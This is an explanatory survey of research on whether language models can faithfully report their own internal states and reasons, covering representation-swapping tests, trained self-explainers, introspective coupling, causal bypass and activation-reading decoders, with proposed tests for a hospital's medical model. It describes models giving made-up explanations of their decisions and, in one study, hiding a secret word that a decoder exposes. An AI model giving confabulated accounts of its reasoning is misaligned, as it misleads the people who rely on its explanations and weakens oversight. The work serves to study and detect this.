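A model with access to some of its internal states may not have access to all of them. In a study published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues examined which representations a model can put into words. They found that only a limited set qualifies, and they call this set a global workspace. The name comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available for speech, memory and planning once the brain broadcasts it widely. A similar arrangement in a language model would not show that the model is conscious.

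Researchers can test whether a model's report about its internal state is causally grounded by replacing one of the model's representations with another. Suppose a model is working out how many legs an animal has, and the text describes a spider without naming it. If researchers replace the representation of a spider with that of an ant, an answer that depends on it should change from eight to six. If the model's account of which animal it had in mind also changes from "spider" to "ant", the same representation affects both the answer and the report, so the report is causally grounded.

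The model would not be able to base a report on processing outside the set, but it could still produce one by drawing on what people usually say about such tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition looks like an example, although the tracing study did not test whether the model could report the two paths that produced the sum. Similarly, a medical model might be able to report that it was considering heart disease but not how much weight it had given the patient's age. Its explanation could then include the right concepts but a made-up account of how they led to the diagnosis.

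### From an injected thought to an ordinary decision

To give a doctor the reasons behind its diagnosis, a model would have to report which of its activations made a difference. These experiments instead test whether a model can detect an injected disturbance. In the doctor's case nothing has been injected, and the diagnosis depends on many activations that are all normal for such a patient. A model that could detect every injection might still be unable to report which of these activations affected the diagnosis. Naming an active concept isn't enough either, since it may have had no effect on the diagnosis.

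To bring the experiment closer to the doctor's question, researchers could inject the pattern for a flat ST segment while a model assesses a patient whose ST segment is normal, and ask for its reasons if the diagnosis changes. But the pattern might only make the model more likely to write "ST segment", as an added pattern might have done with "risk-seeking". Morris and Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing, according to Macar and colleagues. A better test is the one described earlier for age, in which researchers change only how much a finding affects the diagnosis.

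Lindsey's experiment with the forced word comes closest to asking a model for its reasons, and the result is discouraging. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own, it also explained why the word had come to mind. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives two examples. In one, the explanation was bizarre and the model soon backed away from it. In the other, the explanation was plausible and the model gave it confidently. But Lindsey had put the word there himself, and the model had accepted it because of the pattern he had added.

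## Training a model to explain itself

If models don't give accurate reasons without training, developers can try to teach them. A developer could give a medical model 10,000 patient records, with and without the patients' ages, and record whether each diagnosis changed. She could then train the model to answer the question "If the age were removed, how would your diagnosis change?", using the recorded results as the right answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares self-explaining models with MYCIN, which could print the rules it used. A network has no rule to print, so the developer has to get the answers from experiments.

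The main worry is that the model will learn to recite explanations without using any information about its own decisions. Suppose age changes the model's diagnosis mostly for patients with a flat ST segment. The model, or any other model trained on the same examples, could learn this pattern and repeat it for new patients. The examples also describe the model as it was before this training, which adjusts its weights and may change its diagnoses. If the diagnoses change, a model that only recites would describe decisions it no longer makes.

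### Three kinds of question

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- **Features.** What sort of text activates a given pattern? If the pattern appears at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The training answers came from a public collection of feature descriptions.
- **Internal changes.** While a model completes "Paris is the capital of", researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". Does the completion change, and if so, to what?
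- **Parts of the input.** A multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: A". Would the model's answer change without the hint, and if so, to what?

The researchers trained a copy of the model under study to answer the questions and left the original unchanged. For comparison, they trained a different model on the same examples. The table shows how often each explainer was exactly right about Qwen3-8B, meaning it correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

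| Question | Copy of Qwen | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal changes | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Parts of the input | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer on only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that the answer would change on about half.

The features came from Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model scored each explainer's descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with those in the collection. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and a much larger Llama with 70 billion weights scored 63.9. The copy also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35%.

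### Does a copy have an unfair advantage?

For the first two kinds of question, software inserted the activation pattern into the explainer's input. Different networks use different numbers to represent "city". A copy uses the same numbers as the original, but a different model first has to learn to translate them. The copy may therefore do better because it represents concepts the same way, which wouldn't show that it understands the original's reasoning.

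The feature results support this objection. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model under study, scored 77.0, about the same as the copy. The larger Llama's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers fitted a linear translation between the two models' activations. On a harder test with complete activations, the translation raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8, still below the copy's 49.7. A better translation might close the remaining gap, or the copy might have some further advantage.

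The questions about hints contained only text, so the explainer had no activations to translate. A copy of Qwen still had an advantage, because it could work out its own answer without the hint and give that as Qwen's. Llama had to learn where Qwen's answers differed from its own. A model very similar to Qwen would be a fairer comparison, as in the grammar study by Song, Mahowald and Hu, but Li and colleagues compared the copy only with Llama on these questions.

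Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they studied real conversations, but training made both of their models much better at predicting their own behaviour in new cases, including cases from a source not used in training. A model trained to explain itself can therefore be useful even if an outsider could explain it equally well. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models describe themselves on new kinds of task, but did not establish what information they used.

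### Explaining a model that has changed

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used a single model both to answer the questions and to explain its answers. They tested whether the model's explanations would change to match its behaviour as training altered that behaviour.

Suppose Qwen3-8B at first answers A with the hint and B without it. The training example then gives "would change to B" as the explanation of what removing the hint does. After training, Qwen3-8B might answer B either way, so the true explanation would be "would not change". If it has only learned to recite explanations from training, it will still give the old one.

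The training reduces a loss with two parts:

loss = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

In the first part, q is a question about the effect of the hint, e is the recorded explanation, and p(e | q) is the probability the model gives that explanation. The loss falls as this probability rises. The second part, called a regulariser, penalises the model for changing its answers, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the original and current models both give A 80% and B 20%, KL is 0. If the current model instead gives each 50%, KL is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

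With λ set to 1, Qwen's behaviour still changed on about a fifth of the questions. Its explanations matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though every training example described the original behaviour. The researchers call this introspective coupling.

They found it on three tasks. The table shows how often the model's explanation fitted the current behaviour in cases where the original and current behaviour required different explanations.

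| Task | What the researchers changed | Explanation fitted current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A hint | 79% |
| Moral judgements of Reddit posts | An instruction that framed the story | 82% |
| Refusing or answering a request | The user's stated role, such as a teacher | 63% |

To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's answers and explanations. This copy, which was very similar to the changed model, explained that model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the changed model itself.

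### Do the answer and the explanation share a cause?

The researchers also looked for a link inside the network. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to one but not to the other. They copied activations from one question into the other, at one layer and one position in the text at a time. They measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and how much it changed the explanation.

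The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the regulariser, 0.527 in one trained without it, and 0.20 in the original. The prompt for the explanation also contains the exam question, so some changes would affect both outputs anyway. The low correlation in the original model suggests that this overlap can't account for most of the link.

The explanation has to state the answer that the model would give without the hint, and the evidence is weaker for that answer. The effects were smaller, and the answer and the explanation changed together only when Guo and colleagues copied activations from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't. They could not explain the difference.

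### When the effect disappears

Without the regulariser, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. A λ of about 0.005 was enough for the effect to appear. Guo and colleagues suspected that the training explanations had to agree often enough with the model's current behaviour. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with that behaviour and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% agreed, the model explained its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When 60% or fewer agreed, its explanations matched neither well.

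Agreement doesn't fully explain the effect. The effect was also absent when the researchers trained a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves, unless the addition had a high enough rank (the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer). It was absent up to rank 80 and appeared at 96. A very low learning rate, which makes each training step small, also removed it. A high learning rate made it stronger, even though the model's behaviour then moved further from what the training explanations described. Guo and colleagues report this as evidence against their hypothesis.

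They also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's own behaviour in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The 70% threshold therefore does not hold in general, perhaps partly because the experiment that produced it used a learning rate five times higher.

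*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that developers can't compute the right explanations once and reuse them for later stages of training or other models, because an explanation's faithfulness depends on the particular model's decisions. Faithfulness does depend on the model, but Guo and colleagues' results show that a model can still learn something general from explanations that are partly out of date.

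Their best evidence for this comes from nonsense questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" gives to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained a model on answers to these questions, but gave it explanations only for real exam questions. The model then correctly explained how a hint would affect its answers in 90.5% of cases for these nonsense questions, and in 79.8% of cases for nonsense questions it had never seen. A second model, which had not been trained on the nonsense answers, did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour.

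The model can't have memorised those explanations. It may have worked out what it would answer without the hint, which would be the kind of self-simulation Binder and colleagues proposed. But each model learned to explain only one kind of influence, so the results don't show that a model trained on hints could report the effect of a patient's age. Training also works poorly if an influence almost never changes the decision, because the model can then do well by always giving the same explanation.

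### Reports that bypass the state

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a simpler kind of report that they could check exactly. They trained small models to report internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. If the neuron is usually active at the names of drugs, a model could estimate the neuron's activation at "tetracycline" from the word alone.

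After ordinary training, the models' reports followed the natural values closely. The researchers then replaced the values while the models ran. For values in later layers, at words well before the end of the text, the reports followed the new values no better than chance. The models had learned to give accurate reports without using the state they described.

To prevent this, Tang and colleagues also replaced the values at random during training and trained the models to report the replacements. The word was then no longer a reliable clue. This removed most of the bypass, and it also improved reports of natural values in unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. They recommend testing reports on both natural and replaced values:

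| Natural values | Replaced values | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The report bypasses the state |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects tampering but can't read its normal state |
| Accurate | Accurate | The report depends on the state |

The trained models could not report on neurons or layers left out of training. Tang and colleagues also accept that their models only translate a value into a report, much as a probe does. This would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who require a second-order representation.

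Another way to discourage bypass is to keep the training answers up to date. Geiping argues that when an answer describes a state the model is no longer in, the model can learn to produce it only by guessing from the context. He therefore took each answer from the same run of the network that he used for training. Many of his questions were about mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A typical question was which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In one of the models, a random guess would be right 1 time in 256.

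The models learned to answer many such questions, but they apparently did not learn to report what share of the routing weight went to the leading expert. When training had changed the right answer, they mostly gave the current one. When two experts were almost tied, the models usually named one of them but could only guess which one the router had ranked first.

### Comparing 32 pairs of models

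A preference may involve many parts of the network, so researchers can't check a report about one by replacing a single neuron's value. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) instead tested whether a model's decisions and reports depended on the same parts. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for invented characters with numerical preferences, as in Plunkett and colleagues' study, but never to report those preferences.

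An early version of the model already chose well, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences shown in its choices, compared with 0.83 for a later version. The researchers added a small set of new weights to each version and trained both sets on the same new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately.

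They then estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the model's decisions and how much it contributed to the model's reports. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

The difference seems to depend partly on where the model stores the preferences. In the models that reported accurately, decisions and reports both relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, the reports also relied most on layer 38, but the decisions relied most on layer 49, which may be too late for the reports to use what the model had learned. Consistent with this explanation, a smaller Qwen model reported poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only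 the first 10, 15 or 20.

In a more direct test, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the added weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many of these weights to recover the same share of the full effect.

The two groups' scores overlap, so this comparison can't yet certify an individual model. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later version, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the versions. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

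### A separate model that reads activations

A developer can also leave the medical model unchanged and train a second model, called a decoder, to read its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In one test, that other model was playing a game in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The decoder's answers correctly identified both the secret word and the aim of the game.

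In that case the first model had not explained itself. As Geiping points out, a decoder's output isn't available to the model it describes. A doctor who asked the medical model for its reasons would still get its usual reply, and would need someone with access to the model's activations to run the decoder. But the decoder describes the model the hospital uses, whereas training a model to explain itself may also change its diagnoses.

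*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that decoders too may bypass the model's internal state, by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. Asked what had led to the diagnosis, a decoder might recover the phrase "flat ST segment" and guess the reason from it, as a cardiologist could.

Guo, Tang and Geiping each trained a single model to report on itself. Li and colleagues trained explainers that fall between this approach and a decoder. Each explainer was separate from the model it described, as a decoder is, but the most successful ones began as copies of that model.

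### How to test a trained explainer

A hospital that buys a model trained to explain itself should ask for three kinds of test.

One test uses behaviour that the developer left out of the training. It should involve new patients, and some questions should be about influences that the model never learned to explain, such as a colleague's opinion in the notes. The developer should also train a nearly identical model on the same explanations. If that second model predicts the first model's decisions as well as the first model does, the first model's reports are not evidence that it has privileged access to its own workings.

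In the second test, the developer changes the model's behaviour by training it further on diagnoses in which age counts for less, without adding any explanations. The developer then repeats the experiments to find out when age now matters. The informative patients are those for whom the old and new explanations differ. A high average score could hide a failure on these patients, because a model that repeated the old explanations would still be right about everyone else.

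The third is the test of causal grounding described earlier, in which researchers alter the network so that age no longer affects the diagnosis and check that the model stops giving age as a reason. They also need to check the model's reports when the network is unaltered, since a model might detect the alteration without being able to report its normal reasons.

The hospital should ask for these tests on every kind of influence it wants the model to report. Tang and colleagues' models could not report on neurons outside their training, so a model that passes the tests on age may still fail them on blood pressure.
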